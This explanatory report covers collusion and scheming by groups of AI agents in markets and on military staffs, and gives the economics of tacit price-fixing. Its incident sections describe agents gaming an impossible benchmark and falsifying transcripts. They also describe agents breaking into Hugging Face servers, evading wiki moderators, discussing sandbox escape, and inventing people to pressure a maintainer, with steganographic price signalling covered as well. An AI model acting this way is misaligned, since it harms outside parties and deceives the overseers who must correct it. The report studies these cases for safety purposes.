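# Predicting and preventing scheming by interacting AI systems in economic and military settings

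## What it means for a group of AI systems to scheme

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions as well as answering questions. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers and set prices, and armed forces have begun to try out AI tools that help officers plan. As agents become more common, they interact with one another more often, and a group of them can act against the people it serves even when each member seemed safe when tested alone. Economists know a version of this problem from cartels, in which firms that ought to compete keep prices high together. AI safety researchers came to the problem through the worry that a single system might hide what it is doing.

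Most current agents consist of a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) and software that lets the model use tools. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, such a system is an agent because it repeatedly plans a step, takes it and observes the outcome before planning again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system is two or more agents linked so that what one does can depend on what another does. The link may be a message or just a file that both can edit. When many copies of the same system run at once, each copy counts as an agent.

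A petrol retailer might let an agent set the prices at one station. Every hour the agent reads the price at the station across the road, posts its own and records the sales that follow. The other station also uses an agent, but that agent has a different principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from universities and AI companies, notes that German stations widely adopted simpler pricing software from 2017. On a military staff, one agent might summarise intelligence reports, a second might turn the summary into possible courses of action, and a third might check those against the commander's orders. All three have the same principal. This military example is not yet common practice. The software company Palantir already has language-model tools for military planning, but the businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in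 2026 rarely connected several agents on purpose, except in programming.

### From one schemer to a group

For a single system, scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the principal or developer did not intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) treats both the concealment and the unintended goal as necessary. An agent that openly takes more computing power than its rules allow is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those of the people in charge, but it is not scheming because it hides nothing. An agent that hides how capable it is to serve a goal of its own is scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares scheming to a stock trader breaking the law to earn more and covering their tracks. To an observer, a trader who does this well looks as law-abiding as an honest one and better at the job.

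Both parts of the definition become less strict when it is applied to several agents instead of one. The goal may belong to no single member. Hammond and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but saying so of the colony predicts its behavior very well. They likewise ascribe goals to a group of AI systems wherever doing so helps predict what the group will do. Their hypothetical example is a set of moderation programs on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each is instructed only to raise engagement or filter out unwelcome posts. In 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. In 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but this is weak evidence for a goal that only the group had, because the agents were after the answers to a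 test that each of them was already taking.

A group can likewise conceal a plan even if none of its members conceals anything. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that had Anthropic's model Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and pass them to other copies of Claude. A monitor that looked at one copy at a time saw little to object to. The humans in that case meant harm, but harm can also emerge from a group without malicious humans. Reid and colleagues describe failures in which many individually reasonable actions together cause the damage and no single step is decisive. A group can also lack a virtue that all its members have. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that does not.

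A group of AI systems can scheme even if no member intends the outcome. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that an agent may have learned to collude without having any internal state that amounts to knowing about it. Questioning such an agent would not reveal the collusion, because the agent has no knowledge of it to report.

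In markets, AI agents can collude without scheming, a complication that the literature on single schemers tends to overlook. Scheming, by definition, goes against an agent's own principal or developer. A fuel retailer's pricing agent that learns to keep prices high alongside its rival is following the retailer's instruction to earn more, though drivers pay more as a result. The agent will therefore pass a test of whether it faithfully serves its principal. On a military staff, collusion and scheming overlap more, because the person whom the agents mislead is usually their principal.

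### Miscoordination, conflict, collusion and correlated failure

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate or compete, and by how closely the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, two copies of a language model controlled cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. When one copy was trained to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other an Indian convention of pulling over to the left, they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

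Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap, when all of them could have done better. War and overfishing are both examples. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Escalation, in which each side responds to the other with a more forceful step, is also a form of conflict.

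Collusion is cooperation that people did not want. Hammond and colleagues expect much miscoordination to disappear as models improve, because it largely results from a lack of skill. They do not predict the same for conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse.

Correlated failure should be included alongside these. It occurs when many agents go wrong together because they share a model, a context or a source of influence. Hammond and colleagues treat it as a risk factor, a condition that can contribute to other failures, which is reasonable for a general theory. But someone investigating an incident needs to consider it separately, because from outside it can look exactly like collusion. Idowu and colleagues call telling coordination from mere correlation the fundamental challenge in monitoring.

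| Failure | Petrol stations | Military staffs |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Two agents of one retailer each assume that the other has ordered fuel | Two agents of one staff send supplies to the same unit and none to its neighbour |
| Conflict | Agents of rival stations each reserve every tanker delivery in case they need it, and both run short | Agents advising opposing sides each recommend a stronger reply to the last move |
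| Collusion | Agents of rival stations hold prices up together | A planning agent and the agent that checks it both leave out a report that would sink the plan |
| Correlated failure | Agents built on one model misread the same holiday forecast and all raise prices | Agents built on one model all mistake the same sensor fault for an attack |

Anderson describes two routes to correlated failure. A bad idea can spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a codebase that thousands of copies work on, can make them all misbehave at once. The first route is close to collusion because the agents influence one another, but no agent's conduct depends on the others keeping an agreement. Anderson considers such failures less dangerous than coordinated scheming but thinks that AI companies underestimate them. Companies argue that a model is safe by citing evidence that it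 has no lasting secret goal, but this evidence does not rule out correlated failures.

The remedies differ too. If two agents make the same error without communicating, cutting the channel between them does nothing, but replacing one of them with a different model may fix the shared error at once.

### One price, three kinds of collusion

Suppose two petrol stations face each other on a country road. The competitive price, at which neither gains by changing its own price alone, is €1.60 a litre. Together, the stations would earn the most if both charged €1.80.

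In the explicit version, one agent sends the other a message proposing that both charge €1.80, and the other accepts. Anyone who reads the messages can see the deal.

In the tacit version, the agents exchange no messages and make no agreement. Each watches the other's price and has learned that the other follows any cut within the hour, so a cut wins few customers and costs a good deal. Both prices drift up to €1.80 and stay there.

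In the secret version, the agents do send each other messages about tanker deliveries, and the retailers' compliance staff read all of them. An agent tells the other what price to post tomorrow through the order in which it lists the delivery times. Hiding a message inside an innocent one is called steganography.

Drivers pay €1.80 in all three cases. "Explicit" and "tacit" describe how the agents coordinate, while "secret" describes what an overseer can see, so the labels can overlap. A deal struck in plain words on a channel that no overseer knows about is both explicit and secret. The line between explicit and tacit matters greatly in the law on human cartels, but it may not hold for machines. If an agent posts €1.80 for one minute at three in the morning, when nobody is buying, it is hard to say whether it has set a price or sent a message. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction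 will apply to agents whose communication looks so unlike ours, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) adds that many forms of AI collusion may not be unlawful.

A correlated failure could lead both agents to post the same price. If the two retailers license the same model and it overestimates holiday demand, each agent will independently post €1.80. A price cut at one station distinguishes this from tacit collusion, because only colluding agents will react to the cut as a breach of their arrangement.

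### Teamwork or collusion

Idowu and colleagues use "boundary problem" to mean the difficulty of telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion. The two station agents might use their delivery messages to share a tanker, which saves money and fuel. They could just as easily use the same channel, and the same readiness to help each other, to fix prices. The problem also arises in training. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training its agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another in the Hugging Face attack. A developer who trained away all such deference would lose much of the benefit of having a team.

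Researchers have tried to define collusion by harm, by rules and by concealment. Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) formalised the harm test, which *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises. Collusion ordinarily includes a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues keep only the last, because the damage is the same whether or not the agents act in secret, and because they did not want to assume that software has intentions.

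The definition compares how the parties behave now, π′, with how they would otherwise behave, π, using U for how well a given party does. The behaviour π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, every colluder does better under π′, so that U(π′) > U(π), and every victim does worse, so that U(π′) < U(π). It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria, which means that no party could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. In the example of the stations, π is charging €1.60, π′ is charging €1.80, and the drivers count as parties. If the stations set a price only once, €1.80 is only weakly collusive, because either station would gain by charging €1.79. If they set prices every day and a cut leads to weeks of low prices, staying at €1.80 can be the best that each can do, in which case the collusion is strong.

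The test is clear but too broad on its own. Two drones of the same army that work together against an enemy would meet it, because they benefit at the enemy's expense, but no commander would call that collusion.

A second test is whether the agents broke the rules that the system's designer intended, and a third is whether they hid what they did. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) combines all three tests, defining collusion as secret coordination that departs from the designer's intended rules and benefits the colluders at others' expense. It also counts tacit coordination as a form of collusion, which is hard to reconcile with requiring secrecy. Petrol stations that collude tacitly, for example, do so through prices they display publicly. If the designer is a retailer who asked for profit, tacit collusion may not break the designer's rules either, and then it meets only the harm test.

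The tests also disagree about the Hugging Face attack, but in the opposite direction. The agents hid their coordination and broke the limits that OpenAI had set, so the attack counts as collusion under the tests of rules and concealment. The harm test is hard to apply, as Rose and colleagues point out, because it requires the colluders to end up better off. The agents gained nothing obvious beyond progress on a goal that OpenAI had given them, and it is unclear whether a language model has consistent preferences by which to measure a gain.

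Their solution is to let an outside party, such as the operator of a platform, decide which actions are harmful. A group then colludes if its members communicate, which includes watching one another's past actions, and go on to take a harmful action. Ideally, they would also require that the action would not have happened without the communication, but they drop this condition because an investigator often cannot rerun events with the messages removed. As a result, two copies of one model that exchange a few words and then make the same mistake may count as colluding. The operator may also overlook actions that harm others but not itself, since a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale is not harmed when prices rise.

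The most workable definition draws on both sides of this dispute: collusion is coordination between agents that benefits them, or the goals assigned to them, at the expense of people the rules are meant to protect. This covers the Hugging Face agents because it includes assigned goals, and it excludes the two drones because it counts only coordination at the expense of protected people. Collusion does not have to be secret, though secrecy makes it harder to find. No definition settles whose rules count. For example, if the patrol agents of two hostile armies learned to avoid each other, they would be defying both commanders but might spare the civilians between them.

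In a market, the protected people are mostly consumers, and the sign of harm is a price that stays above the competitive level because the agents react to each other. A high price alone is not enough to show harm of this kind, since a shortage of crude oil would also raise prices. Agents can also do the same damage by dividing up customers so that each faces no competition for its share.

On a military staff, coordination between AI agents is against human interests when it misleads commanders or bypasses them. Agents mislead a commander if together they filter out the doubtful reports and present one course of action as the only sensible one. They bypass a commander if an agent without authority to act gets an authorised agent to act for it, a pattern Reid and colleagues call a "confused deputy". A human veto offers little protection if the human lacks the time or information to use it well.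 In 2003 an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, its operators had one minute to override it, and they trusted the machine. That case involved a single system with no hidden aim. If a second agent had confirmed the target, the operators would also have had to judge whether it had checked the target independently.

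Escalation between opposing sides fits neither description. The agents on each side may report faithfully to their commander and wait for orders, and the crisis can still worsen because each side's response gives the other a reason to respond in turn.

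## Recorded cases of AI agents coordinating without permission

The best-documented cases of AI agents coordinating without permission date from the summer of 2026, and all of them happened during training or testing. In the largest, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came with a longer technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July.

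### How the agents found one another

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers closed off from each other and often from the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a package library that many sandboxes shared, where one agent could read whatever another wrote.

The first known message dates from 12 May. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run needed a protein database it could not reach, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note in the library asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. By 26 May, agents had used tips from these notes to reach the internet.

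OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents from communicating through the message board. One of its teams saw an agent using it in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were posting there, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the library. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the board, but the people leading the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

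The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a secret string called the "flag". The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved this way, which they had not intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

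On the evening of 8 July, an agent that went by PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Wijk and colleagues found that, three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them reasoned, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Impossible tasks were the main trigger. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with a solvable task would usually have had little reason to look for help. Agents were also more likely to reach the board the longer OpenAI let them reason.

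### How the group organised its work

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and they could have received full marks by submitting these flags. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also read the transcript, the record of what each agent did, and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. The agents spent days trying to fool this check and attacked another company in the process, but OpenAI had not implemented the check, so none of this raised their scores.

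About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, which let it work for longer. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and PHASEONE[big] set other agents to work on three approaches: swapping the programs under attack for easier ones, tampering with the transcripts, and tampering with the scoring. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted one often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. It was influential but did not command the group, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

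The agents also developed rules for working together. They began a message with HOLD to ask others to wait, and used VETO to block a proposal. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead.

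Some experiments put an agent's own task at risk. To learn how the scorer worked, for example, an agent had to end its run and arrange for information to reach the board afterwards, when it could no longer benefit. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent promised to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it to "please honor commit" and said the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent eventually took part, citing fairness and the value to the group.

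This was less selfless than it looks. Agents that had already seen a generated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did. Before agreeing to stop, one agent with a very large budget left reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed the experiment on the scorer prepared to run it on itself, but called it off minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too high.

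### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. A second agent repeated this and shared the details, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing.

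Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them soon joined it, though some perhaps only briefly. The share had been about 20% before an agent confirmed that the files were readable. Including agents that found the board later, about 700 took part.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, including all of the attack's main coordinators, and investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents might be responsible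 for the attack.

### Peers and wrongdoing in the agents' reasoning

Investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
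| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of these agents expected the attack to help them pass the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But elsewhere on the board, agents routinely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing.

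The agents often recognised that they were doing something wrong. In the transcripts that the investigators checked for this, none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that stopped because nobody had authorised it to touch Hugging Face's systems. A second agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and resumed.

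Agents sometimes objected on ethical grounds. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. OpenAI also found agents that refused to join, and some that took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. But no agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one.

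Whether this was scheming depends partly on whom the agents were hiding from. Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, and all of these entries were small, obvious tests of the method. The agents said they aimed to fool the scorer. They also frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about deceiving people. In one of the most serious examples in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description.

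The finding about people deserves some caution. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read it. They noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

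### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that agents were using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, as a message board. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the agents were working on a test of web research and that their web access was supposed to be controlled. They discovered that they could edit public wikis as well as read them.

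OpenAI agents left about 18,000 posts on a public wiki over six weeks under 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They swapped test answers and discussed how to get out of their sandboxes and how to pose as the wiki's moderators. An agent could use more than one name, so the number of names is not a count of agents. As noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* points out, their task was to answer timed questions and included no instruction to collaborate. They still settled on a meeting place and left directions for later agents.

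The agents also kept going when people intervened. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. This is better evidence of evading human control than most of what the investigators found in the Hugging Face case, where the agents were mainly concerned with software.

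Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 other websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where they made nearly 30 edits. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on some simple text-sharing sites, many about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. The list of sites was still growing the next day, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

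OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to OpenAI, and inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the incident was a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, promised to publish a framework for reporting them, and denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

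That reply leaves the main charge unanswered, because OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, but did not say when. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. In its account of 26 August, OpenAI said that agents had found ways to communicate during training in "rare cases" and gave a made-up example in which they traded test answers through a shared web page, but it did not mention the wiki.

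### Mythos 5 and the accounts left for later agents

The third case involved a different developer's model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

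In the most serious sequence of events, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. An agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with any other agents that faced the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Agents in later runs found and used them.

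This is much weaker evidence of a group at work than the OpenAI cases. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and AISI describes no division of labour. But the case does show that agents can cooperate across runs without being active at the same time. Anything one agent leaves on the open internet can reach the next, so evaluators can't assume that runs are independent just because each starts with a fresh agent.

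### Why the agents coordinated

OpenAI traces the communication to how it trains agents to work in teams. In some training tasks, an agent can delegate parts of its work to subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. OpenAI believes that agents learned from this that collaboration helps, and then collaborated even without the tool. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board was open, so it may have learned to use such boards from direct experience.

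That evidence fits the explanation but does not establish it, because OpenAI has not reported training a comparable model without the team exercises. The Mythos 5 case could help settle the question. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, though this is unconfirmed. He would be less worried if that training explained most of the behaviour. Agents may instead learn to seek out others as a general strategy for reaching goals, in which case removing the team exercises would not be enough to prevent it.

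Reward-seeking explains the agents' goals. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including cheating that the graders miss. In one training task, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Such attempts became more common as training went on. Willison suspects that reward-based training is the main explanation for the whole episode. The July attack happened during an evaluation rather than during training, though, so it must have reflected habits that the model had already acquired.

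A drive to score well also explains the link with impossible tasks, and why the "poisoned" agents gave up a run they thought they had lost. It explains less well why agents gave away discoveries for nothing, which fits better with training in teamwork. Agents also broke the rules when the task was possible. In some of AISI's runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution, but in others the agents had everything they needed.

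Imitation of peers is the hardest of the three to measure. The remark about "peers doing it" and the agent that treated another's GO as permission both suggest that the group changed what its members were willing to do. But as Anderson observes, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents on it were not a random sample. They were also nearly all copies of one model with similar problems. Many might have attacked on their own if each had learned separately that Hugging Face's files were readable. The figure of over 90% therefore combines peer influence with a shared inclination to attack. Separating the two would take an experiment in which some agents learn of the opening but not what the others are doing.

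These explanations can all be true at once. Reward-seeking gave the agents a reason to look for help, training in teamwork made other agents an obvious source of it, and seeing peers take part made it easier for an agent to continue despite doubts.

### Tests with the safeguards off

The testers wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, so they removed safeguards that apply to ordinary users. OpenAI ran the July evaluation without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and Anderson notes that the models had been made less likely to refuse such work. AISI also switched off the developers' filters and gave its agents open access to the internet. AISI did not tell the agents to leave real people alone, and it is unsure to what extent they understood that the people were real.

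OpenAI found that the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce the tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is good reason not to treat the July numbers as a forecast for ordinary use. But the test measured break-ins, not the tendency to form a group, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to equip hundreds of others, so the risk from a large group may fall by less than the risk from each member.

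OpenAI's monitors, which check chains of thought for signs of trouble, were not running on the evaluation either. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim is a little generous, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the breach. Alerts also help only if people act on them, and in June staff had traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue.

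### Passing a test and keeping a bargain

In all three cases, the agents were trying to complete tasks people gave them. They collected passwords and administrator rights along the way, but there is no sign in the known transcripts that they wanted power for its own sake. Clark (2026) worries in *Import AI 472* that private channels could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals of their own. In the Hugging Face case, the group's aim stayed modest despite days of conversation.

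None of the cases took place in a market or an army, where the incentives can be very different. One agent's passing grade took nothing away from another's, so agents lost little by sharing a discovery. A petrol station that keeps to a high price, by contrast, gives up customers it could win by charging a cent less. The cases show that agents can find a channel to communicate, divide up work and persuade one another to take risks, but they do not show agents keeping a bargain that each could profit from breaking.

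The agents on a single military staff are a closer match, since they serve one principal and may well share a model. The agent that resumed an attack because a peer had written GO treated that message as an order from someone entitled to give one, a mistake that would matter a great deal on a military staff.

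## Judging whether a market lets AI agents collude

Companies already use AI to help set prices, and investors have begun to let AI agents trade for them, though a person often still has to approve what an agent proposes. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites two early cases: Delta Air Lines announced that it was using generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, and Anthropic let Claude set the prices in a small real shop. According to *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), Amazon's assistant for independent sellers can now adjust their prices with their approval. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that digital price tags are rapidly replacing paper ones in American grocery stores. Walmart's chief executive says the company does not use the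 tags to raise prices based on the weather, the time of day or the shopper, but they do let stores respond much faster to a competitor's price.

The American brokerage Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May. By late September, over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, which were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day. Robinhood then announced agents built into its app, which need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer switches this off. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. If millions of traders share a few models, correlated failure is a more obvious danger than collusion, because one small investor's agent can hardly move a price or punish anyone. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues,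 2026) notes that the guidance US bank regulators issued in April 2026 on managing the risks of models does not cover agentic AI.

Pricing agents built on language models are too new to have produced much public data, so the best field evidence comes from older software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In local markets with only two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did, so the software's effect depended on the market around it. Economists have a standard way to judge whether a market would let sellers sustain collusion.

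### When collusion pays

Suppose two sellers set prices every month. At the competitive price, each earns N a month. At the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, each earns C. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price while its rival sticks to it earns D that month, which is more than C. From the next month on, the rival charges the competitive price and both earn N.

Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of next month's profit. If δ is 0.9, €100 next month is worth €90 now. Colluding forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Collusion is stable if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

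C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

The numerator is what a seller gains immediately by cheating. The denominator is that gain plus C − N, which is what the seller then loses each month. Every seller must meet the condition, so whether collusion holds depends on the least patient seller.

For example, suppose two sellers each pay 2 per unit and each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units a month. If a seller charges p and its rival charges r, the seller earns (p − 2)(12 − 2p + r), which is highest when p = 4 + r/4. If both sellers follow that rule, they both charge the competitive price of 5.33 and earn 22.22. If they agree to charge the same price p, each earns (p − 2)(12 − p), which is highest at p = 7 and gives 25. If one seller cheats while the other still charges 7, the cheat's best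 price is 5.75, which earns it 28.125 and reduces the rival's profit to 18.75. The threshold is (28.125 − 25)/(28.125 − 22.22), or 0.529.

A smaller price rise is easier to sustain, as Keppo and colleagues prove for a similar model. If the two sellers settle for a price of 6, each earns 24 and a seller that cheats earns at most 24.5, so the threshold falls to 0.22. Agents too impatient to sustain the monopoly price may still be able to sustain a price well above the competitive one.

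A temporary punishment can also deter cheating. In the example, a cheater gains 3.125 in one month and then loses 2.78 in each month of punishment, when prices are competitive. At a discount factor of 0.9, two months of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable.

### Fast repricing and public prices

So far we have assumed that the rival notices the cheating after one month. If it takes k months, the cheat earns D in each of them before punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). The right-hand side is 0.529. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, 0.9⁶ is 0.531, which is just high enough, but 0.9⁷ is 0.478. The rival must therefore notice within six months for the threat of punishment to deter cheating.

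Software that checks rivals' prices every hour or day easily meets that deadline. A seller in the example gains about 0.10 by cheating for one day, and just over a day of punishment erases that gain. Speed can also raise prices when only one seller has it. Lee cites work by Brown and MacKay in which one firm raised prices for all sellers by adopting faster pricing. The slower seller has less reason to cut its price if it expects the faster one to respond immediately.

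Public prices help sellers collude because a seller that sees only its own sales can't easily tell a rival's price cut from a slow month. Keppo and colleagues add this to the model as a probability, ρ, that the rival notices a cheat. The threshold becomes (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)). In the example, with a discount factor of 0.9, collusion at the monopoly price survives as long as the rival notices at least one month-long cheat in eight, so patient sellers can collude even with quite poor information. But public prices also help shoppers find the cheaper seller, which makes cheating more profitable, so their overall effect depends on how many customers compare prices.

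*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested how the information agents see affects the prices they set. Pairs of agents normally charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full price history with a summary, roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level, though individual runs varied widely. Hiding prices worked less well when the two agents had different set-ups. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because the rival kept returning to the highest price allowed. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, compared with 0.36 at the monopoly level and about 0.13 at the top of the competitive range.

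### Patience, information and the number of sellers

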